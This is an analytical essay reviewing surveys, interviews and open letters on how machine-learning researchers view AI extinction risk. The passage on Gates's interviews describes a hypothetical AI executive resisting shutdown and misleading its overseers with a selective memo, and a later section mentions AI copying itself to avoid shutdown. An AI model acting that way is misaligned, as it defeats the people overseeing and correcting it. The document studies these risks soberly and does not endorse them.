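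The median probability that researchers give for extinction is almost no guide to how many of them name it as their main worry. If 1,000 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%, but all named misinformation as their main worry because they see it every day, the median would be 5% and nobody would name extinction. If 600 of them instead thought extinction was impossible and the other 400 thought about little else, the median would be 0% and 40% would name extinction.

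Answers in the UCL survey depended heavily on the form of the question. Besides the open question, respondents got a list of ways AI might harm people's lives and could tick as many as they liked. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% ticked misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent, 59% cybercrime and 47% reduced social interaction. Yet under 9% of answers to the open question mentioned misinformation. Leaving a risk out of an open answer therefore doesn't show that a researcher is unconcerned about it, and this applies equally to the 97% who did not name extinction.

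Still, the two figures are hard to reconcile. Half of ESPAI's respondents gave at least 5%, but far fewer than half of UCL's named extinction. With about eight billion people in the world, a 5% chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected 400 million deaths. Anyone who believed that and ranked worries by expected harm would put extinction above fake news.

Differences between the two samples are unlikely to account for a gap this size. There are several other explanations:

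- Many people probably don't rank worries by expected harm. They may name what is already happening, or what they could do something about.
- Some of ESPAI's 5% is for disempowerment rather than extinction.
- Some respondents may have written 5% to mean only that they couldn't rule extinction out.

All three are probably true of some researchers. To find out which matters most, a survey team would have to ask the same people how likely they think extinction is and where it ranks among their worries, then ask those who gave it a high probability but a low rank why they did so.

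Grace writes that, anecdotally, AI researchers often express more concern about other issues than about human extinction. As she notes, this is compatible with her results. But it is a problem for safety advocates who cite ESPAI as proof that the field shares their fears. A researcher who thinks extinction is possible but worries mainly about deepfakes may have little interest in a campaign about extinction.

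### Optimism about AI alongside worry

The UCL respondents were fairly positive about AI overall. Tech Brew reports that 54% thought it had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, 28% thought the risks were greater. However, the researchers considered it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits, according to the first full report on their answers, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

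Other surveys have found a similar mixture. In one, described by O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) questioned 2,352 AI scientists and used a statistical method to group people by the pattern of their answers. The largest group, 40.9% of the scientists, was "ambivalent", seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists were positive about AI, against 4.4% of the public, and 9.5% were sceptical, against 25.3%. If Bao and colleagues are right, the typical AI researcher is unlikely to think AI is harmless or to want to give up its benefits.

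According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 1,013 AI experts found that they were more optimistic than the public, but that both groups wanted more regulation. An advocate may therefore find more researchers willing to support stricter rules than to agree that AI is likely to be a disaster.

In a 2025 survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to O'Donovan and colleagues. This is compatible with 51% of UCL respondents calling AGI inevitable, since someone can expect it to come from methods nobody has invented yet. But it may help to explain why extinction ranks so low, because it is easy to put off worrying about a danger that depends on a future breakthrough. In the association's survey, 77% also gave priority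 to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. The survey does not show how many of the 77% had extinction in mind.

### What may have changed since 2024

The UCL answers date from July 2024, when AI was much weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped write, describes capabilities as improving faster than many experts expected. In the year before its publication, AI systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level for the first time. Several developers also added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

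It is unclear how such events would affect the ranking. Rapid progress in mathematics might persuade researchers that superintelligence is closer and lead more of them to name extinction. Evidence about biological weapons and cyberattacks would more likely increase the number who name malicious use, which was already at the top.

The closest thing to a newer answer comes from interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They spoke to 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The fear is that AI systems that can improve AI will set off a cycle of faster and faster progress. In the UCL survey a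 year earlier, only 1.6% of answers were about the speed of development.

That comparison exaggerates the change, because Field and colleagues raised the subject themselves by interviewing people about automated AI research, and their 25 prominent researchers are not a representative sample of the field. Those researchers most often worried that power would become concentrated in a few hands and that AI companies would make rapid progress in secret. Extinction was not their main concern.

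Larger recent surveys don't settle the matter either. The most recent ESPAI results, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, are from 2024, the same year as the UCL survey. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a ranking exercise with 272 experts, but 269 of them had worked on AI risk for at least two years, so it can't show what worries ML researchers in general. Sandle reported a majority for slowing or stopping frontier AI, but that isn't a ranking of worries.

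Field and colleagues also found that academics were more sceptical than researchers at leading AI companies about automation leading to explosive growth. The UCL survey may understate concern inside those companies, because 77% of its respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Karanam found that the proportion naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in academia, but "industry" in the UCL sample means any firm whose staff post AI papers, and most such firms are not trying to build superintelligence.

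## How researchers react when given the arguments for extinction risk

Researchers who don't worry about extinction may have considered and rejected the arguments for extinction risk, or they may never have come across them. Safety advocates mainly need to explain themselves better if the arguments are new to researchers, but repeating them will achieve little with those who already know them and think they are wrong. A few studies have presented the arguments to researchers and recorded their reactions. Most are small, and most of the people who ran them were sympathetic to the arguments.

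### Interviews with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. All but five had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) examines which of them found the arguments convincing and whether the conversations had any effect.

Each interviewee heard two arguments, illustrated with an imaginary AI chief executive:

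- **The alignment argument.** A highly intelligent AI will end up pursuing something other than what its designers had in mind, which makes it dangerous. The owners might tell the AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, but nobody knows how to turn that instruction into mathematics that a system can optimise.
- **The shutdown argument.** Highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them, and this is dangerous. An AI chief executive that needs approval for its plans might send its overseers a one-page memo that omits the awkward facts, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

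Interviewees were divided on both arguments. Of the 95 who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both. Of the 91 who responded to the shutdown argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 51 called it invalid at some point. Many interviewees were evidently still forming a view as they talked.

Those who rejected the alignment argument mostly said that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch failures before release, or that alignment didn't need to be perfect. The usual replies to the shutdown argument were that nobody would design a system's objective that way and that people would supervise it. Seventeen interviewees considered misuse a bigger problem than misalignment.

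Extinction is not part of either argument. Someone who accepts both has agreed that advanced AI could be dangerous, which is a much weaker claim than that it will kill everyone.

Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a lot for a conversation of an hour or less. But Gates didn't ask what the effect was, so a researcher who became more sceptical could also have answered yes. The study also had no comparison group, and few researchers had accepted the original invitation, so those who did were probably more receptive to the arguments than average.

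It was hard to predict who would be affected, since neither a researcher's sympathy for the arguments nor their view of when AGI would arrive made much difference. But researchers who thought AGI would never happen rarely reported changing their minds, and Gates concluded that expecting AGI is more or less a prerequisite for worrying about it. Even that expectation was unstable, as nine of the thirty people who said at some point that AGI would never arrive also estimated when it would.

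Researchers who found the arguments convincing did not necessarily want to work on the problem. Of the 55 people Gates asked, 13 were potentially interested, but almost all of those 13 said they would need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. None of the 12 who later did something new at work had expressed interest during the interview. Gates took this as a reason to offer researchers concrete problems close to their own work rather than "general philosophical ideas".

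### Which texts researchers liked

The same preference appeared when researchers rated introductions to AI safety. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave eight texts and talks to about 28 randomly selected authors from three leading ML conferences. Each participant rated all eight from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they found them. The table shows the resulting ranking, with equals signs for ties.

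| Overall | Text or talk | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| 4 | John Schulman, *Frequent Arguments About Alignment* | 3= | 2= | 4= |
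| 5 | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, *Current Work in AI Alignment* | 6= | not given | 4= |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, *Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning* | 6= | 6= | 4= |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | 8 | 6= | 8 |

Steinhardt, Bowman and Schulman are ML researchers writing for other ML researchers, while Carlsmith is a philosopher. In their written comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fear, and wanted material that was "realistic" rather than "speculative".

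One explanation is that ML researchers are used to judging claims by experiment. Carlsmith asks them to follow a long chain of premises about systems that nobody has built, which they have no familiar way to check. Steinhardt starts from researchers' own observation that systems can change qualitatively as they get larger.

But the top-rated text also makes much weaker claims. Steinhardt's posts make no explicit claim about extinction and barely mention alignment, whereas Cotra and Carlsmith argue most directly that AI could be catastrophic. A commenter under the results worried that gentler introductions might lead people to work on topics less relevant to existential safety. Perhaps researchers disliked the other texts' conclusion rather than their style. Gates and Burns did not ask how much each text had changed anyone's mind about extinction, so the ranking is a poor guide to which was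 most persuasive.

Raters could also see the authors' names, so some of the ratings may reflect reputation. Gates's talk is a partial counterexample to both explanations. It came second even though Gates is not an AI researcher and spends most of the talk on alignment and existential risk. But its subject is what other ML researchers think, which may have made it feel less like an outsider's lecture.

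The exact ranking matters little with so few participants. Steinhardt's mean score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone also had the same suggested reading order, so earlier texts may have influenced opinions of later ones. The low ranking of Carlsmith's talk is more convincing because it came last or joint last on all three questions.

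### A randomised reading test

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether reading about the danger changes opinions. About 1,090 people received the survey, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. Of the respondents, two thirds were academics and about ten were AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the study.

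Respondents rated nine statements drawn from objections in Gates's interviews. The table shows the share who agreed with each of six statements before reading anything, then each group's average rating from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
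| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

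Since 77% of respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people generally overstate them, at least a fifth thought both. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, and keeps hearing others say 90%, could easily hold both views. An advocate who quoted only the 77% would mislead people about how the field is likely to receive an unqualified claim that AI will cause human extinction.

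Each respondent then read one of four short texts, which the survey software assigned at random:

- Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which summarises the alignment problem
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that focuses on other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk and served as the control

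Afterwards they rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect, and readers of quite different texts responded similarly. Respondents rated Russell's text the most plausible and convincing. One respondent complained about a reading, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to extrapolating naively from a graph.

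Field suggests that opinions barely moved because researchers hold coherent worldviews and may be defensive about them. That may be right, but the test could have detected only a large effect. Only 87 people went on to the final part of the survey after the reading, about 22 for each text. To produce a clear result, a text would probably have had to shift opinion by most of a point on the five-point scale, which is a large change for five minutes' reading. The test gives good reason to doubt that a short excerpt transforms researchers' views, but it can't show that arguments make no difference.

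ESPAI offers a larger but less direct test of Russell's argument. In the 2023 wave, some respondents read a summary of his claim that advanced AI will give people what they literally ask for, which may not be what they want. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 54% said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought the problem was harder than others in AI. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. ESPAI did not measure their opinions before they read the summary, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind. The results do suggest that many researchers will grant that alignment is important and difficult without treating it as an emergency.

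### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Answers to the nine statements tended to be correlated, and Field describes two outlooks. Researchers who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also prefer to build AGI sooner. Researchers who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect self-preservation drives to emerge and to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

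The labels make the division sound sharper than it is. The links between beliefs are mostly weak, and Field's diagram of them includes correlations as low as 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The average academic was close to neutral on most of the statements. Many researchers probably hold a mixture of both outlooks. At least one in five think the risks are both overstated and worth worrying about, which doesn't fit neatly into either outlook.

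Field relates the division to Steinhardt's distinction between engineering and philosophy approaches. Researchers who take the engineering approach start with problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. Those who take the philosophy approach consider the limit of very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible with today's technology. A researcher in the first group may understand an argument about superintelligence and still not see why it should count as evidence.

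### Whether sceptics are simply unfamiliar with the arguments

Field argues that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the alignment literature than from disagreement with it. 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight (keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than their overseers) and 33% for the alignment problem itself.

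Twenty-one percent of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The paper's abstract exaggerates their unfamiliarity with the concept by stating that only 21% had heard of it. The share who had heard of it must be well above 21%, because the 63% includes people who had heard the term but knew nothing more.

Respondents who knew AI safety terms were less likely to be sceptical. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was negatively correlated with that belief (−0.30) and with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated (−0.23). It was barely correlated (0.09) with thinking that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

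A few safety researchers may account for much of this pattern, because they know the vocabulary and strongly reject the idea that AI will be easy to turn off. Their averages are all multiples of one seventh, so it seems that only seven of them rated the statements. If these seven scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion, the whole sample would still show correlations of roughly −0.14 for turning AI off and −0.16 for overstated risks. These are about half and two thirds of the correlations Field reports. Repeating the analysis without the safety researchers would show how much they affect the result, but the paper doesn't do this.

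In the 2023 wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. Even a strong correlation could not show whether studying the question makes people worried or worry leads them to study it. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a much larger gap: 71% of those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. That comparison is best ignored, because the same preprint gives both groups a median of 5% for that outcome, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%.

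Researchers can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of Field's respondents expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, though most knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the standard argument for expecting them. In Gates's interviews, only 41% of researchers had heard of AI alignment, but 30 of those who hadn't called the argument valid after hearing it. Researchers who already knew of alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the argument.

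Researchers' knowledge of basic terms was still patchy more than two years later. In *My hobby*, nablatheta describes betting friends in late 2024 that half the people at NeurIPS wouldn't know what AGI was, then going there and asking. Of 38 people, 24 could say what the letters stood for. Some of the other 14 may have thought about very capable machines without using the abbreviation.

Some researchers make the opposite accusation, that worried people don't understand AI. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The evidence is mixed, but ignorance of machine learning does not seem to explain why people accept the arguments. The most concerned respondents in Field's survey were slightly less familiar with standard ML concepts. In the interviews, however,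 researchers who accepted both arguments had more heavily cited work on average, and Gates found that they tended to be at higher-ranked universities.

### Disagreement among people who know the arguments

If people were sceptical mainly because they didn't know the arguments, long discussion ought to bring the two sides closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes such a discussion, held in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and gave them eight weeks to read, argue and look for the sources of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

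The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention from policymakers and the public rather than to the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they still disagreed.

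Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in almost all economically relevant areas by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics also trusted arguments with many steps less than the other group did, and doubted that they were much use for prediction. But they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, would change their minds.

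These results are good evidence that informed people can continue to disagree, but ML researchers might not behave in the same way. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. The Forecasting Research Institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. The 25 leading researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 are closer to the relevant population. They agreed that AI might come to improve itself repeatedly, but disagreed about when this would happen and how to govern it.

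There may be a third kind of sceptic, who knows the arguments for extinction risk and might find nothing wrong with them, but still waits for something to happen. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* attributes much of the field's inaction to an implicit sense that "the default is everything going well" until there is overwhelming evidence otherwise. This fits the interviewees who trusted that developers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work.

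Many researchers have no developed view of extinction risk, probably because they don't know the arguments, and a good explanation can persuade some of them that alignment is a real problem. Unfamiliarity is much less likely to explain why researchers who have a view reject the claim that superintelligence will kill everyone. Advocates who assume that these critics haven't read enough will often be wrong and are likely to irritate them.

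### The missing test of the unhedged claim

No published experiment appears to have compared an unhedged extinction claim with a hedged one on AI researchers. The closest is a survey at a public event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed the book with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports answers from 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

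The question was about the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Among the ten who described their prior exposure as "expert level", two gave a lower probability and none gave a higher one.

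Two people changing their answers is too little evidence to conclude that the unhedged claim persuades newcomers and puts experts off. The experts may already have known the arguments. They also described themselves as experts in the arguments about existential risk, not necessarily in machine learning. Only eight of the 89 respondents were faculty or academic researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median estimate before the talk was already about ten times ESPAI's. Kestin and Soares had no control group, and Soares was presenting a book he had co-written.

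A proper test would be fairly simple. A random half of a large sample of ML researchers would read an essay arguing that superintelligence will kill everyone, and the other half would read the same essay with the conclusion changed to a 10% chance. Both groups would then say how likely they think extinction is, how much they trust the writer, and whether they would support any of the writer's proposals, and would answer the same questions six months later. The question about trust matters because an unhedged claim could raise readers' estimates of the danger while making them less willing to work with the writer.

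## Which wordings researchers agree to and sign

Without such an experiment, the best evidence about wording is what researchers have agreed to in surveys and signed in public. Four public statements between 2023 and 2026 drew signatures from many AI researchers. None contains an unhedged claim that AI will cause human extinction, and only one is mainly about extinction.

### A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war

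In May and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked whether respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed.

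This statement combines very weak wording ("plausible") with a very strong comparison ("all-out nuclear war"). Someone who sees a 1% chance of such a catastrophe could reasonably call it plausible. But several respondents considered the comparison far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder one. Others objected that AI doesn't make decisions at all, since people choose every system's training data, design and uses. A researcher with that objection could expect a catastrophe and still disagree with the statement.

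Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% underestimates how many respondents were seriously concerned about AI's negative impacts. That is probably right, but people who reject the nuclear comparison and worry about smaller harms are not predicting extinction. Agreeing with the statement is not a prediction of extinction either, because a nuclear war could leave survivors.

Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among respondents from underrepresented minorities (53%). Michael and colleagues suggest this may be because AI already harms these groups disproportionately. If so, some respondents agreed for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence.

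The result is also uncertain because it comes from 327 people, about 5% of the active NLP authors the survey was meant to represent. Of the respondents, 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association.

### A pause that few signers expected

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. FLI asked AI developers to stop, for six months, training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter does not mention a probability of extinction, so people could sign it to support the pause without accepting one.

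The letter had over 50,000 signatures within two months, but nobody knows how many came from AI researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) reports more than 1,500 professors and 1,800 chief executives among the early signers, but doesn't give the professors' fields. Some early signatures were fake because people maliciously added other people's names before FLI improved its checks.

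Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, advised on the text and signed it. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a page on a question-and-answer site, names Elon Musk as the only leader of an AI company to sign. Fortune (2023) lists two more, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, though neither ran one of the largest developers.

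Many signers of the letter calling for a six-month pause disagreed with much of it. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signers and heard from 37, including AI researchers, law professors and company executives. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought the letter's request and its reasons were both wrong.

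All 37 agreed that AI development was moving too fast. They signed to pressure regulators, alert the public or give companies an excuse to be careful. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that you "weigh it up" and sign if the overall sentiment matches your own.

Struckman and Kupiec's sample is small, and they heard only from people willing to discuss their signatures. But FLI had personally approached many of the first signers, so one might expect them to be unusually committed to the letter. If people in this group signed despite rejecting most of the text, it isn't safe to assume the other signers agreed with every line.

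Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, refused to sign because he disagreed with the letter's premise. Other researchers criticized the letter for distracting from harms that AI was already causing.

### Extinction as a priority, with no policy attached

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signers agreed that the world should make it a priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the pause letter, the statement mentioned extinction. It included no probability, date or call for specific action.

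A researcher could sign the statement whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%. Both supporters of a worldwide halt and people racing to build more powerful systems could sign it. The organisers said they wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks.

The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* at launch. The signers also included climate scientists, philosophers and a member of Congress. More than half of the first 50 names on the statement are labelled "AI Scientists" and the rest "Other Notable Figures". The labels are rough, since the second group includes Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer.

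The first 50 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not sign. LeCun said at the time that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of his list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet.

Some people signed even this statement without believing that AI threatened extinction. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, signed it and was surprised by the headlines. He wrote on his blog that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which he considered serious risks but no reason to panic.

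It is hard to know how many others read it that way. The sentence includes the word "extinction", so most signers presumably accepted some risk of it. But pandemics and nuclear war are not usually expected to kill everyone, and a reader could easily take the comparison with them as the main point. Advocates can fairly cite the statement as evidence that prominent researchers take catastrophic risk seriously, but not as evidence that the signers think extinction is likely.

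### A prohibition that signers interpret differently

In October 2025, FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. This policy is much more demanding than a six-month pause, although it applies to a technology that did not yet exist.

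The statement itself does not mention extinction. An introductory paragraph, reproduced in *Statement on Superintelligence*, gives a list of concerns that begins with people becoming economically obsolete and ends with "even potential human extinction". A signer could therefore support the prohibition only because of concerns about jobs or civil liberties.

More than 700 people had signed the superintelligence statement when it launched, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the number later passed 50,000. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and several religious leaders. No published count separates out the AI researchers, so the total is almost useless as a measure of opinion in the field.

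Signers also disagreed about what they were asking for. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell, who said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures. A scientist who signed the same text described it in Asia Times as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Both readings are defensible, because a prohibition that ends when developers can show that their product is safe resembles the rules for new medicines, but would be permanent if nobody could ever show this.

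The definition of superintelligence varied too. The introductory paragraph describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's press release for FLI uses "most". That threshold is considerably lower, so a researcher might want to prohibit one kind of system but not the other.

### Asking for the means to slow down

The main statement of 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from inside the AI companies and was published on 28 July. Its signers ask the US government to support an international effort to create the technology and institutions that countries would need to control the speed of automated AI development. They accept "a real risk" that AI progress will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The text does not mention extinction, and the signers do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

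The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The total later reached 1,324. All the signers worked at AI companies, but not all were researchers. The best-known include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff at those two companies were therefore signing something their employers supported.

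Signers disagreed widely about what should happen next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, might soon be urgent. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping" but called this the first letter of its kind that seemed meaningfully reasonable, because it asked the government for something the companies could not do alone. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed because the option to change pace seemed obviously good.

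Nate Soares, MIRI's president, welcomed the statement but said it was "softpedaling" the danger. The signers begin by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. Soares thought this a strange way to describe a technology when experts disagreed about whether it had a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation. He argued that engineers who disagreed in that way about a bridge would close it. He wanted the signers to say instead that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

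The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's version but defended the published one in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He thought many signers would have dropped out if the letter had used the word "stop", and that its ambiguity about the danger was deliberate and correct. No one has tested his guess about the signers, but it fits what viemccoy wrote. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, also told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

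### Claims and demands compared

The table sets the four statements beside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes a stronger claim than any of them.

| Text | Claim about the danger | Policy demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Serious risks, including loss of control; no mention of extinction | A six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | A risk of extinction that deserves global priority | None |
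| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | "Potential" extinction, mentioned only in the introduction | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | A "real risk" that AI outruns human understanding or control | Development of tools that would make a later slowdown possible |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | Superintelligence built with anything like current methods will kill everyone | A worldwide halt |

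The heads of the leading AI companies seem to have decided what to sign based more on the policy than on the strength of the warning. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 sentence, which mentions extinction but contains no demands. None of them signed the pause letter, whose signatories called for a pause without mentioning extinction. No leader of an AI company had signed the 2025 prohibition by the end of October that year. Amodei later signed the 2026 statement, which lets his company continue without slowing down for now.

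That is unsurprising given their commercial interests, but they might also sincerely object to the policies. Altman told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that the pause letter lacked most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed.

Hinton did not sign the pause letter either, though by May 2023 he had just left Google and had no AI company to protect. He told CNN that if people in America stopped working on AI, people in China would not. Yet he signed the extinction sentence that month and the call for a prohibition two years later. His objection about China would seem to apply to a prohibition too, unless it covered both countries. Perhaps he thought such an agreement had become more realistic, or was worth demanding anyway.

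Dean Ball, a policy specialist rather than an AI researcher, criticised the 2025 statement as too vague to turn into policy. By July 2026 he was working at OpenAI and had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for it. He evidently found a modest request easier to support than an ambitious one with unspecified conditions.

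Bengio and Russell signed the pause letter, the extinction sentence and the call for a prohibition. They do not appear on the 2026 list, which was for employees of AI companies, so we can't infer their opinion of it from their absence.

### The people who did not sign

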